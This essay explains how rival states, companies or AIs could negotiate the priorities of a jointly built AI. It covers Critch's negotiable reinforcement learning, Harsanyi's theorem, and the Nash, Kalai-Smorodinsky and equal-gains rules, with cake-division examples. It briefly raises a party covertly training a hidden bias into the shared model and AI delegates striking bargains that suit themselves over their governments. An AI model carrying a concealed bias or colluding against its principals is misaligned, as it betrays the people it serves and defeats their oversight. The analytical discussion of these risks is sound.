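# How rival parties could bargain over, build and verify a shared AI

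## What it means for rivals to build one AI together

A shared AI is a single system that rival parties build to act for all of them. The rivals may be states, companies or separately built AI systems, and each could instead build or buy its own system. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that can either deploy one extremely powerful AI together or race to build two. A shared AI would have to compromise wherever the nations' wishes conflict, so they must agree on how far it will follow each nation's principles. Racing would leave each nation less time to make sure that its own system is safe. Critch also gives the example of a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands. They could buy one each instead, but the two robots might then come into conflict.

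Nobody has yet reported rival powers building such a system. The literature on it is small and mostly theoretical, and much of what it implies for real states or companies is conjecture.

Critch begins with the bargain because a jointly owned AI will never exist if the parties would each rather have their own. In that case, the philosophical question of whose values it ought to serve is moot. A slow or complicated negotiation can also prevent the joint system from being built, since parties that tire of talking fall back on competing, so making the bargain easier to conduct makes the joint system more likely.

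The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, argued when presenting his paper that rivals should want the joint system anyway. If alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims its builders intend, is as hard as it looks, then a superintelligent AI aligned with one's rival is a far smaller loss than one aligned with nobody, and a race that leads builders to skimp on safety is not worth the risk even for the likely winner. The argument is persuasive only to those who accept that alignment is hard, and MIRI grants that developers differ widely on this. A developer who expects alignment to be easy may still think the race is worth winning. MIRI hopes that formal methods of settling disagreements could offer even that developer something it prefers to racing.

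### The terms of the problem

The household robot's two owners, A and B, are the *parties*, the rivals that would own the system or have it act for them. The robot is the *shared AI*. Suppose it has one free hour every evening, which A wants it to spend cooking and B wants it to spend gardening.

A party's *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much that party values it, and these numbers can be used to compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose A values an elaborate dinner at 10, a simple one at 7 and no dinner at 0. A coin toss between the elaborate dinner and none is worth 5 to A on average, so A would rather have the simple dinner for certain. Similarly, suppose B values a full hour's work on the garden at 10, half an hour at 7 and neglect at 0.

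The *policy* is the rule the shared AI uses to choose an action for every history of observations. In Critch's formal version, the rule takes everything the machine has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next. "Cook, unless it has not rained for three days" is a small part of a policy. A complete policy also covers what the AI does if the oven breaks or B moves out, whether or not the owners thought of those cases.

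Each party can calculate its expected utility under a given policy, which is the average of its utilities over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no change to it would benefit one party without making another worse off. A robot that stands idle for half its hour fails this test. (Critch's formal definition is slightly looser, and excludes a policy only if some alternative would be better for both parties at once.) Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't guarantee fairness. A robot that cooks elaborately for A every night and never touches the garden passes, because any help for B would take time from A. Critch similarly observes that a system that maximises one nation's utility without regard for the other's is Pareto optimal, though no one would expect two nations to agree on it.

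One reason they would not agree is that each has a *fallback*, which is what a party expects to get without a deal. Negotiators call it the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. If A can afford her own robot and B cannot, A has the better fallback. For the two nations, the fallback is the outcome each expects from the race.

A *priority weight* is the number the shared AI multiplies a party's expected utility by before adding up the results for all parties. The robot can spend its hour in three ways. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it would score them as follows.

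| Use of the hour | Worth to A | Worth to B | Score at 0.6 and 0.4 | Score at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate dinner | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Garden only | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Half an hour on each | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the weights are more even, the robot divides its time. Once A's weight passes 0.7, the robot cooks every night and B gets nothing, so a party can lose a lot by making a concession that looked modest.

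The *specification* is the document in which the parties agree how the shared AI should behave and whose interests it should serve. The robot's specification might include the line "When the owners' orders conflict, tell both of them before acting." The policy is what the machine does, and it can differ from the specification even when the parties agree completely on the wording.

### Bargaining, enforcement and verification

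Any deal between rivals raises two problems: bargaining over which outcome to aim for, and enforcing the deal so that nobody cheats. For example, A and B may agree in good faith on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, after which A secretly adjusts the robot. A tamper-proof robot would prevent that, but A and B must first decide what to lock in. Theorists can study either problem by assuming the other is solved, but real parties can't separate the two as easily, because a party that expects cheating will ask for different terms.

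For AI systems, verification is a separate question from enforcement. It means checking whether the machine the parties have built follows the policy they agreed on. If engineers wrote the machine's aims as readable code, the two would hardly differ, because both parties would read the program and then guard it against changes. But developers train modern AI models with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can simply read the resulting policy off the numbers. Two parties can therefore complete every step of an agreed training plan without cheating and still be unsure what they have made. One of them could also have cheated during training and left the model with a concealed tendency to favour its side.

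Critch's model leaves this difficulty out by assuming that the parties have common knowledge of the policy, meaning that each knows what it is, knows that the other knows, and so on. Even the developer of a trained model does not fully know its policy. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures would be especially likely in a conflict between AIs and humans, partly because AI systems are uninterpretable and their capabilities are hard to measure. He is writing about AI as humanity's opponent, not about a model that rivals own together, but the opacity is the same. It would matter most where one party had done most of the training and so knew things about the model that the other could not check.

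### How the idea developed

The idea predates models of this kind by some years. Wei Dai described it in July 2008 in *trade or merge?*, a short message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai started from two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, and bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because one side knows what the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the continuing expense of making sure that the people who run the merged firm work for its owners. Dai suggested that two AIs would have the same options, but that merging would suit them much better. They would create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would avoid perpetual agency costs because each would need to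 check the new AI only once, during its construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

Dai conjectured from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one. The conjecture assumed that the AIs could state and average their utility functions, and that the construction process would leave no doubt about the result. Two months later, Dai (2008) qualified it in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointing out that two AIs, each rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory, may find no rational successor that both would accept, although they could agree to merge into one that violates those standards. Forum discussion in 2009 then developed the merger into a way to enforce a deal without a court, called joint construction, in which the parties build the new agent while all of them watch and then hand over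 their resources to it.

Critch's 2017 paper applied the idea to human owners and gave it a formal model. His two parties differ in both what they want and what they believe about the world, and he works out how a Pareto optimal machine must treat parties that disagree about facts. He acknowledged that this was far from a usable method of negotiation. Two of the six gaps he lists are that his result ignores the parties' fallbacks, and that a party may gain by misreporting its beliefs and aims to the machine or by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

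The most recent version is broader and less mathematical. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how advanced AIs might settle disputes over resources by first making commitments and then bargaining. He lists several things they may bargain over, including the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec (a specification in the sense used here), the allocation of computing power, legal settlements and payment for AIs' labour. DiGiovanni does not require his agents to maximise expected utility or to be able to inspect one another's source code, so his account fits trained models better than Dai's does. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, meaning relevant facts that one party knows and the other cannot check. He acknowledges that both assumptions are unrealistic, but doubts that dropping them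 would change which remedies for conflict look most promising. The assumptions matter a good deal for a shared AI, because they remove the question of how anyone would confirm that the successor follows its spec.

Over these eighteen years, the object of the bargain has moved closer to what developers handle in practice. Dai's AIs agreed on a formula, and Critch's nations agreed on a complete policy. DiGiovanni's agents would negotiate a document, which lawyers and diplomats could also negotiate.

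### Who the rivals are

Dai and Critch had different kinds of rivals in mind, and conclusions about one kind may not hold for another. Critch considered human institutions, such as states and companies. An institution has no utility function that an engineer could copy into a machine. Its members disagree about its aims, which may change with the next government or board. Critch notes that even one person's utility function is notoriously hard to specify to a machine, and expects that the machine would have to learn it.

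Human institutions also continue to exist after the deal. Dai's AIs are rivals with their own aims, but they can in principle transfer everything to their successor and cease to exist as separate agents. A state that has helped to build a shared AI remains outside it, keeps its army and treasury, and may come to regret the deal. It is then an owner with an agent working for it, the same relationship that causes agency costs in a merged corporation. Dai's argument that AIs would escape those costs is therefore much weaker for governments, unless they checked the shared AI so thoroughly during construction that nobody needed to monitor it afterwards.

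AIs that act for human institutions fall between these cases. DiGiovanni's examples of bargaining include algorithmic trading and diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. When a government sends an AI to negotiate, the government is still the party, but it has to ask whether its delegate is pursuing its interests before it considers the shared AI. Two delegates might strike a bargain that suits both of them but neither government. DiGiovanni's model leaves out the choices of the AIs' human developers, such as whether to train them to be cooperative, so it cannot show how likely such a bargain is.

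### A shared AI compared with a treaty

Rivals can also cooperate while keeping separate AIs, for example by signing a treaty that limits what each system may do. Each AI still serves its own owner within those limits, and each owner can still alter its AI in private, so the parties must monitor one another for as long as the treaty lasts. If they build a shared AI instead, they have only one system to check, and they can do much of the checking while they build it. But they take a larger risk, because a party that has put its resources under a shared AI with a concealed bias may have nothing to fall back on, while a party to a broken treaty still has its own AI.

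Counting machines is not a reliable way to tell the two arrangements apart, because a group of separate minds could amount to one shared AI. Dai argued that minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function. This should work as well as a merger, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, could enforce and verify the change. Dai also noted that the process might stop when only two groups remain, because they would have no third party to trust. Two great powers would have this problem from the start.

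Rivals might also use an AI to enforce a treaty between them. The essay *freeing thucydides* notes that rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust with enough hard power to bind them. It proposes giving an AI control of weapons, because the AI could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it will follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Such an AI would enforce limits on the powers but would not pursue their interests, so the arrangement is closer to a treaty than to a shared AI in the full sense. The powers would still have to agree on its rules and verify that it follows them. According to the essay, the plan depends on AIs being able to construct such a deal and on humans trusting the AIs. Rival states would therefore have to trust a machine that the other side helped to build.

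## How to divide the machine's priorities

A and B cannot build a shared AI until they agree how much it will do for each of them. This bargain is simplest when they agree about the facts, know each other's interests and are truthful about what they would do without a deal. Real parties rarely meet these conditions, and even those that do can disagree about the terms.

Critch gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between two parties, A and B. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, so the robot can give A and B utilities of (30, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 30). It can also choose among these at random. If it gives A the whole cake one time in ten and splits it evenly otherwise, the expected utilities are 21 for A and 18 for B. To extend Critch's example, if A expects 10 without a deal and B expects 5, both will sign only a deal worth at least 10 to A and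 5 to B.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

The usual case for adding up the parties' interests with priority weights rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that A, B and the shared AI all rank gambles by expected utility, and that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever A and B both are. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

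U(AI) = w(A) × U(A) + w(B) × U(B) + constant

If two gambles have the same expected utility for A and the same for B, the AI must rate them equally, so its rating can depend only on those two numbers. For A, B and the AI, a coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two. Only a weighted sum of the two numbers, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way. If the AI must also prefer whatever both parties prefer, neither weight can be negative.

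Critch derives the same formula for a machine that acts over time, provided that the parties share the same beliefs. A policy is then Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. In his geometrical argument, the pairs of expected utilities that the machine can reach form a convex polygon, because it can choose at random between policies. Every point on the polygon's boundary is the furthest point in some direction, and the weights are the components of that direction.

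The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. If A's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives B the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives A everything. All of these policies are Pareto optimal, but giving one party the whole cake would leave the other worse off than no deal.

"Equal weights" has no meaning until the parties agree on units. If A doubles all her numbers and the engineers halve her weight, the robot behaves exactly as before. Equal weights may still seem the natural choice, and Harsanyi used his theorem to argue for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare.

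### Three bargaining rules

Bargaining theorists define a bargaining rule as a formula that takes the available utility pairs and the fallbacks and returns one pair. They list properties that a rule ought to have, called axioms, and work out which rules have them. Below, a and b are the utilities that A and B get from the deal, and a₀ and b₀ are their fallbacks.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the first such rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed two highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. His axioms, in the modern wording of Kıbrıs's survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), are as follows.

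- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto optimal pair.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the pair, among those that leave neither party below its fallback, with the largest product of gains:

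(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

Splitting the cake evenly gives A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 15, for a product of 150. On the way to (30, 0), B loses two points for every point A gains, so the product at (21, 18) is 11 × 13 = 143. On the way to (0, 30), A loses two points for every point B gains, so the product at (18, 21) is 8 × 16 = 128. The product keeps falling in both directions, so Nash's rule gives (20, 20).

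The same figures show why the axioms require this answer. Scale invariance lets us measure A's gains in units of 10 and B's in units of 15. The even split becomes (1, 1), while (30, 0) becomes (2, −0.33) and (0, 30) becomes (−1, 1.67). No option or mixture of options gives gains that add up to more than 2. If the menu contained every pair adding up to 2 or less, it would be symmetrical, and the parties would choose (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. The real menu is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence they choose it there too.

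That last step is controversial, because it means that options the parties would never choose have no influence on what they do choose. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms. They kept the first three and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity: if new options appear and the best that the other party could hope for stays the same, a party must not end up with less. Again exactly one rule qualifies. Let a₁ be the most A could get while B still receives its fallback, and b₁ the most B could get while A receives hers. The rule picks the best pair at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

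(a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀)

Between (20, 20) and (30, 0), the available pairs satisfy b = 60 − 2a, so when B gets 5, A gets 27.5. Between (0, 30) and (20, 20), they satisfy b = 30 − a/2, so when A gets 10, B gets 25. A could therefore gain at most 17.5 and B at most 20. If each gets the same fraction t of its maximum gain, A ends with 10 + 17.5t and B with 5 + 20t. Substituting these into b = 60 − 2a gives 55t = 35, so t is 7/11 and the outcome is about (21.1, 17.7).

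Kalai's equal-gains rule of 1977, which Kıbrıs calls the egalitarian rule, picks the best pair at which both parties gain the same amount:

a − a₀ = b − b₀

If both gain g, then 5 + g = 60 − 2(10 + g), so g is 35/3 and the outcome is about (21.7, 16.7). According to Kıbrıs's account of Kalai's result, this is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, translation invariance and a strong form of monotonicity. Translation invariance means that moving the zero of a party's scale changes nothing, and this form of monotonicity means that no party ever loses when new options appear. The rule is not scale invariant, because it compares A's points directly with B's.

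Monotonicity would matter for a machine whose abilities grow. Suppose that engineers discover a new policy worth 28 to A and 17 to B.

| Rule | Original outcome | Outcome with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (20, 20) | (28, 17) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (21.1, 17.7) | (23.5, 19.1) |
| Equal gains | (21.7, 16.7) | (23.9, 18.9) |

Under Nash's rule, B loses three points because the machine has become more capable, so B would have a reason to keep the new policy out of the design. Under the other two rules, both parties gain. The equal-gains rule guarantees that no new option will leave either party worse off, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't, because an option that raises one party's maximum possible gain can leave the other with less.

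### Why agreeing on weights is not enough

After the parties agree on one of these outcomes, they still have to build a machine that produces it, and priority weights may not be able to do that. Suppose they give A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3. The even split scores 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 20 = 20, and giving A the whole cake scores 2/3 × 30 + 0 = 20. Every mixture of the two also scores 20, so the machine could choose any of these options. If it gives A the whole cake, B gets nothing, which is worse than B's fallback of 5.

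The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains outcomes both lie on the straight edge between (20, 20) and (30, 0), so either is optimal only if A's weight is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. With those weights, every point on the edge scores the same, including one that B would never accept. Any small change in the weights makes the machine choose one end of the edge. Elsewhere, the exact weights hardly matter. For example, the robot would split the cake whether A's weight was 0.4 or 0.6.

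Critch lists this among the open problems of his approach. The weights pick out an edge of the polygon, and some points on it may fall below a party's fallback. Forbidding the machine to go below either party's fallback would rule out (30, 0), but it would still rank all points on the edge from (20, 20) to (27.5, 5) equally.

One remedy is to write the mixture into the specification. Critch's model lets the machine make a single random draw before it starts and then follow the chosen policy permanently. For equal gains, the draw should give A the whole cake with probability 1/6 and split it otherwise, so the parties could roll a die. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, the probability is about 11 per cent. Although the equal-gains gamble is fair, B will lose it one time in six and will then be better off without the deal, so the parties need a machine that B cannot withdraw from after the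 draw. If there were a new cake every week, and the parties valued each week separately, the machine could alternate between the two divisions instead, and B would never face one large loss.

Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that the straight edge becomes a curve, on which each set of weights has a single best point. He leaves the form of the adjustment open. In the cake example, let p be the probability that A gets the whole cake instead of half, and suppose the machine subtracts 0.3p² from A's utility before adding up the score. The subtraction is less than a hundredth of a point when p is 1/6, but it makes every weight for A between about 0.667 and 0.680 lead to a different p. A weight of 0.6689 produces almost exactly the equal-gains outcome. The parties would have to set the weights very precisely, though. If they rounded 0.6689 to 0.67, p would rise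 to about a quarter and B would lose more than a point and a half. Negotiators would probably find it easier to agree on an outcome first and let engineers work out the weights.

### Comparing one party's utility with another's

A ranks equal gains first, Kalai-Smorodinsky second and Nash third, and B ranks them in the opposite order. Each could defend its first choice on principle, and much of the argument would be about whether A's points can be compared with B's.

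A utility function records which gambles a party would accept, but not whether a point means as much to A as to B. Any rule that relies on that comparison needs an exchange rate from somewhere else. Suppose B reports the same preferences on a doubled scale, so that the options are (30, 0), (20, 40) and (0, 60) and the fallbacks are (10, 10). The equal-gains rule now gives (24, 24). B gets only 12 on its original scale instead of 16.7, because each of its gains looks twice as large. A machine that maximises the plain sum shifts the other way and becomes indifferent between splitting the cake and giving B all of it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agreements do not change.

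The mathematician Lloyd Shapley noted in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) that negotiators may compare utilities to find the largest total (efficiency) or a fair division of the profit (equity). In the cake example, a single exchange rate serves both purposes. If 15 of B's points count as much as 10 of A's, the even split gives equal gains and the largest total. This is the rate used above to derive Nash's solution, and it comes from the options and fallbacks, without any information about how much either party needs the cake.

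Scale invariance therefore lets parties avoid an argument about whose interests matter more, which should appeal to rival states that would never settle it. The drawback is that, under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff that the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. When neither side is averse to risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway, at 1/2. If the candidate becomes averse to risk, the tariff drops to 1/3 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A party that fears risk because it is poor would therefore get a worse deal.

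### Power and ethics

Another dispute is whether a deal's terms should reflect the parties' power or some ethical standard that ignores it. According to Kıbrıs, we can read a bargaining rule either as describing what self-interested negotiators will agree to, which is how Nash understood his own rule, or as prescribing what a good arbitrator would tell them to do.

The argument for dividing priorities according to power is practical, and it led Critch to start with the bargain. A party that would do better alone will not join. If A could get 22 without a deal, she would refuse an even split, however fair, even though a deal worth 24 to her and 12 to the other party would leave both better off than no deal. An ethical rule requiring the even split would then leave the parties with two competing machines.

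Theorists can also represent differences in bargaining power that don't come from the fallbacks, such as greater patience or skill. Kıbrıs describes a weighted form of Nash's rule that raises each party's gain to an exponent before multiplying. If A's exponent is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, the outcome for the cake is (24, 12). These exponents work differently from priority weights. Priority weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give A the whole cake and leave B below its fallback, while the weighted Nash rule never leaves a party below its fallback.

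The case for ethics rests on how the parties got their fallbacks. A may have the better one through luck, theft or an arms build-up, and a rule that starts from fallbacks carries that advantage into the shared AI. Such a rule also rewards further theft or arming. If A raises her fallback from 10 to 15, B's utility drops from 20 to 17.5 under Nash's rule and from 16.7 to 13.3 under equal gains, although the cake has not changed. A might get the same benefit by exaggerating her fallback. In this example, equal gains is the worst of the three rules for the party with the weaker fallback, because it preserves the full difference between the two starting points, even though it sounds the most egalitarian.

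A rule that ignored fallbacks could maximise the total or maximise what the worse-off party gets. Both methods split this cake evenly, but in general they conflict, so parties who agree to be ethical may still disagree about the outcome. The practical argument seems decisive about the limits of a deal, since no party will sign something worse than its fallback, whatever principle supports it, but it has less force within those limits. With fallbacks of 10 and 5, A could end up anywhere from 10 to 27.5 on the Pareto boundary, so ethical arguments could still affect the outcome considerably.

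### What happens when agents hold different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what this kind of disagreement does to artificial agents. The setting is companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them against each other. In one of the paper's games, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two has the highest Nash product. Three respectable principles therefore recommend different plans, and players who follow different principles may end up at different concerts.

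The researchers trained agents on repeated versions of four games. Two, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate. The others were the concert game and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which full cooperation benefited one player more than the other. The researchers used two learning methods. In one, an agent takes its opponent's learning into account as it learns. In the other, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns to cooperate according to a stated measure of joint welfare and punishes an opponent that stops cooperating.

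Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution. In the other two games, their performance dropped slightly when they had learned the same measure of welfare and sharply when they had learned different ones. In the coin game, some tit-for-tat agents treated an opponent's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable measures instead of one. An agent that noticed its opponent following a different measure would pick again from its list, and would punish only real defection. In the concert game, the agents now failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either of two measures ended up following whichever one its opponent insisted on. For example, if A would accept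 any of the three bargaining rules and B would accept only Nash's, they will use Nash's.

These were small games, and the agents knew each other's rewards exactly, so the results show that such failures can occur but not how often they would occur between advanced systems. The games also involved separate agents. A shared AI needs only one norm, so the same disagreement would arise earlier, between the negotiators. In DiGiovanni's 2026 model, agents make commitments before they bargain, which suggests another way for the disagreement to arise. If one agent has committed to accept only equal gains and the other only Nash's division, they will fail to agree even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

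### Agreeing on a rule

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem, because every rule favours somebody. Using a further rule to choose between rules raises the same problem. The Center adds that building one joint system prevents its makers' AIs from fighting each other but does not settle who gets how much. The parties also cannot count on sharing an instinct for fairness. The paper cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent of the sum, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

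Kıbrıs describes a procedure by the economist Eric van Damme that partly solves the problem of parties disagreeing over which bargaining rule to use. Each party names a rule. If the rules give different results, the parties remove every outcome that gives someone more than that person's own rule did, apply both rules to what remains, and repeat. Suppose A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A's rule first gives her 21.1. Her share falls to 20.5 after the first round of removals, then to 20.2, and keeps shrinking towards the 20 that Nash's rule gives her. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium of this game is for both parties to name Nash's rule.

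The result explains some of the appeal of Nash's rule but does not settle the dispute. A would first have to accept the procedure, and she could foresee its outcome. The procedure also fails against some rules. If A named equal gains, for example, striking out outcomes above her 21.7 and B's 20 would leave both rules' answers unchanged, so they would never converge.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects today's developers to find agreement easier than their more capable successors would, because they don't yet know which arrangement will favour them but can see that conflict would be disastrous. The cake example supports this. Suppose A and B know that one of them will have a fallback of 10 and the other 5, but each thinks they are equally likely to get either. Each can then expect an average of 20 under Nash's rule, 19.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 19.2 under equal gains, so both would choose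 Nash's. Once they learn who has the better fallback, A has a reason to change her mind. Early agreement would therefore be easiest between rivals that are roughly equal, since a state or company with a clear lead already knows which rule it would prefer.

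## When the parties disagree about facts

The previous section's bargaining rules and Harsanyi's theorem both assume that the parties agree about probabilities. When they disagree, a machine that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can miss deals that both would prefer. Rival states disagree about many things, probably including how a powerful AI will turn out, so Critch worked out what a Pareto optimal machine must do for parties whose beliefs differ.

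### A bet over the cake

His example reuses the cake from the previous section, but the robot now looks at it through a camera before dividing it. The picture will have either a red or a green tint. A is 90 per cent sure the tint will be red, B is 90 per cent sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks. The tint doesn't affect the cake, and each party still values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20.

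Suppose the robot gives A the whole cake if it sees red and gives B the whole cake if it sees green. A is 90% sure it will see red, so A expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. B is 90% sure it will see green and also expects 27. An even split would give each of them 20, so both would rather bet on the color than share, although one of them is certain to get nothing.

No fixed weights produce this policy. A robot with fixed weights scores the three possible divisions after seeing the tint, but the tint doesn't change the scores, so the robot makes the same choice for both colours. The exception is when A's weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot could use the colour to break a tie. Critch shows that this doesn't help. At 2/3, for example, B can never expect more than 20.

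The robot can carry out the bet if its weights change when it sees the tint. Under Critch's rule, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the robot saw. If both weights start at 0.5, a red picture changes A's to 0.45 and B's to 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.9 and 0.1. A's weight is now above the threshold of 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. After a green picture, her weight is 0.1 and B gets the cake.

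If each party were only 60 per cent sure of its colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, less than the 20 from sharing, so both would prefer to share. The robot also splits the cake under the rule, because a red picture raises A's weight only to 0.6. The two calculations agree at every level of confidence. If each party assigns probability p to its colour, the bet is worth 30p to each, which is more than 20 when p is above 2/3. The winner's weight after the robot sees the picture is also p, so the robot stops splitting the cake at the same threshold.

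Even this milder disagreement can be useful when the starting weights are unequal. With a fixed weight of 0.7, A would get the whole cake every time. If the weights shift, hers becomes 0.78 after red and 0.61 after green, so the robot gives her the whole cake if the picture is red and splits it if the picture is green. A expects 26 from this and B expects 12. If they had used dice to give A the same 26, B could have expected at most 8.

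### The general result

Critch describes each party's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker that cannot see the full state of the world. At each step, the machine receives an observation that depends on the current state. It then acts, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old one and the action. A and B must agree on what the machine can observe, what it can do and how many steps it will take. They may disagree about which states are possible, how actions change the state and how reliably observations reflect it. Each party also has its own utility function over the whole sequence of states.

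Critch also assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. People normally revise their opinions when they see how others bargain, but these parties have already finished doing so. Each knows exactly what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind.

The geometrical argument from the previous section still works if each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of weights, it maximises

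w(A) × E_A[U(A)] + w(B) × E_B[U(B)]

where E_A is an average that uses A's probabilities and E_B is one that uses B's.

Critch then treats this sum as the goal of a single decision-maker in an imaginary world. That world begins with a coin toss, which lands on A with probability w(A) or on B with probability w(B). The world then works as the chosen party believes, and the machine's score is that party's utility. The machine never sees the result of the toss. Its average score equals the sum above, so a policy is Pareto optimal for the two real parties if and only if it is the best policy for the imaginary world.

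Decision theorists already know what the best policy looks like in a world of this kind. The machine should treat each observation as evidence about the coin and update by Bayes' rule. The probability that the coin landed on A is proportional to w(A) multiplied by the probability that A would have given to the observations so far. This leads to Critch's main result, Theorem 8. After any history, the machine must choose the action that maximises

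w(A) × P_A(observations so far) × E_A[U(A), given the history and the action]

plus the same expression for B. When it calculates these expectations, it must assume that it will follow the same rule at every later step, so one solves the problem for the last step first and works backwards. The probabilities take the machine's own actions as given, which means that a party gets no credit for predicting what the machine itself will do.

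The machine must therefore use A's beliefs to judge how well an action serves A, and B's beliefs to judge how well it serves B. It must also shift priority towards whichever party better predicted the machine's observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities they assign to those observations are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. The machine doesn't need to store any weights, but if it doesn't act as though it had weights that shift this way, there was another policy that both parties would have preferred when they signed.

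The imaginary coin also explains why two rational AIs may find no rational successor acceptable to both, a problem Dai raised in 2008. An ordinary rational agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function, and what it wants does not depend on which beliefs turn out to be true. Critch's machine behaves as if the facts and the correct values were linked, so it treats evidence for A's view of the world as evidence that A's wishes are the right ones to satisfy. Critch calls this link a fiction and notes that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" this way.

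Small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose the robot sees a new picture every day, tinted either red or green. A thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of being red, B thinks 40 per cent, and A is right. Each red picture multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. After a hundred days with sixty red pictures, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the weights started equal, B's is now about 0.0003, so the robot has practically stopped working for B. A system that ran a country's infrastructure would receive far more than a hundred observations.

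### A small experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) restated the theorem in terms of the machine's changing belief about the coin and built a simple agent that follows it. They used FrozenLake, a test program in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with two kinds of goal. A wanted the agent to reach the first kind and believed every move would work as intended. B wanted it to reach the second kind and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

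In one run the ice was not slippery. The agent first headed for B's goal, but each successful move counted slightly against B, because B had thought success only 80 per cent likely and A had been certain of it. Eight successes reduced B's weight relative to A's to 0.8⁸ of its starting value, or about a sixth, and the agent turned towards A's goal. In the other run the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. A had considered this impossible, so her weight dropped to zero and the agent went to B's goal. No later observation can restore a weight of zero, so a party to such a deal should be very careful about claiming certainty.

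The researchers also estimated how the losing party would see its prospects during each run. They simulated a hundred continuations from every position along the path, using the loser's beliefs about the world. B's expected reward held up until the agent changed direction and then fell sharply, while A's disappeared after the first slip.

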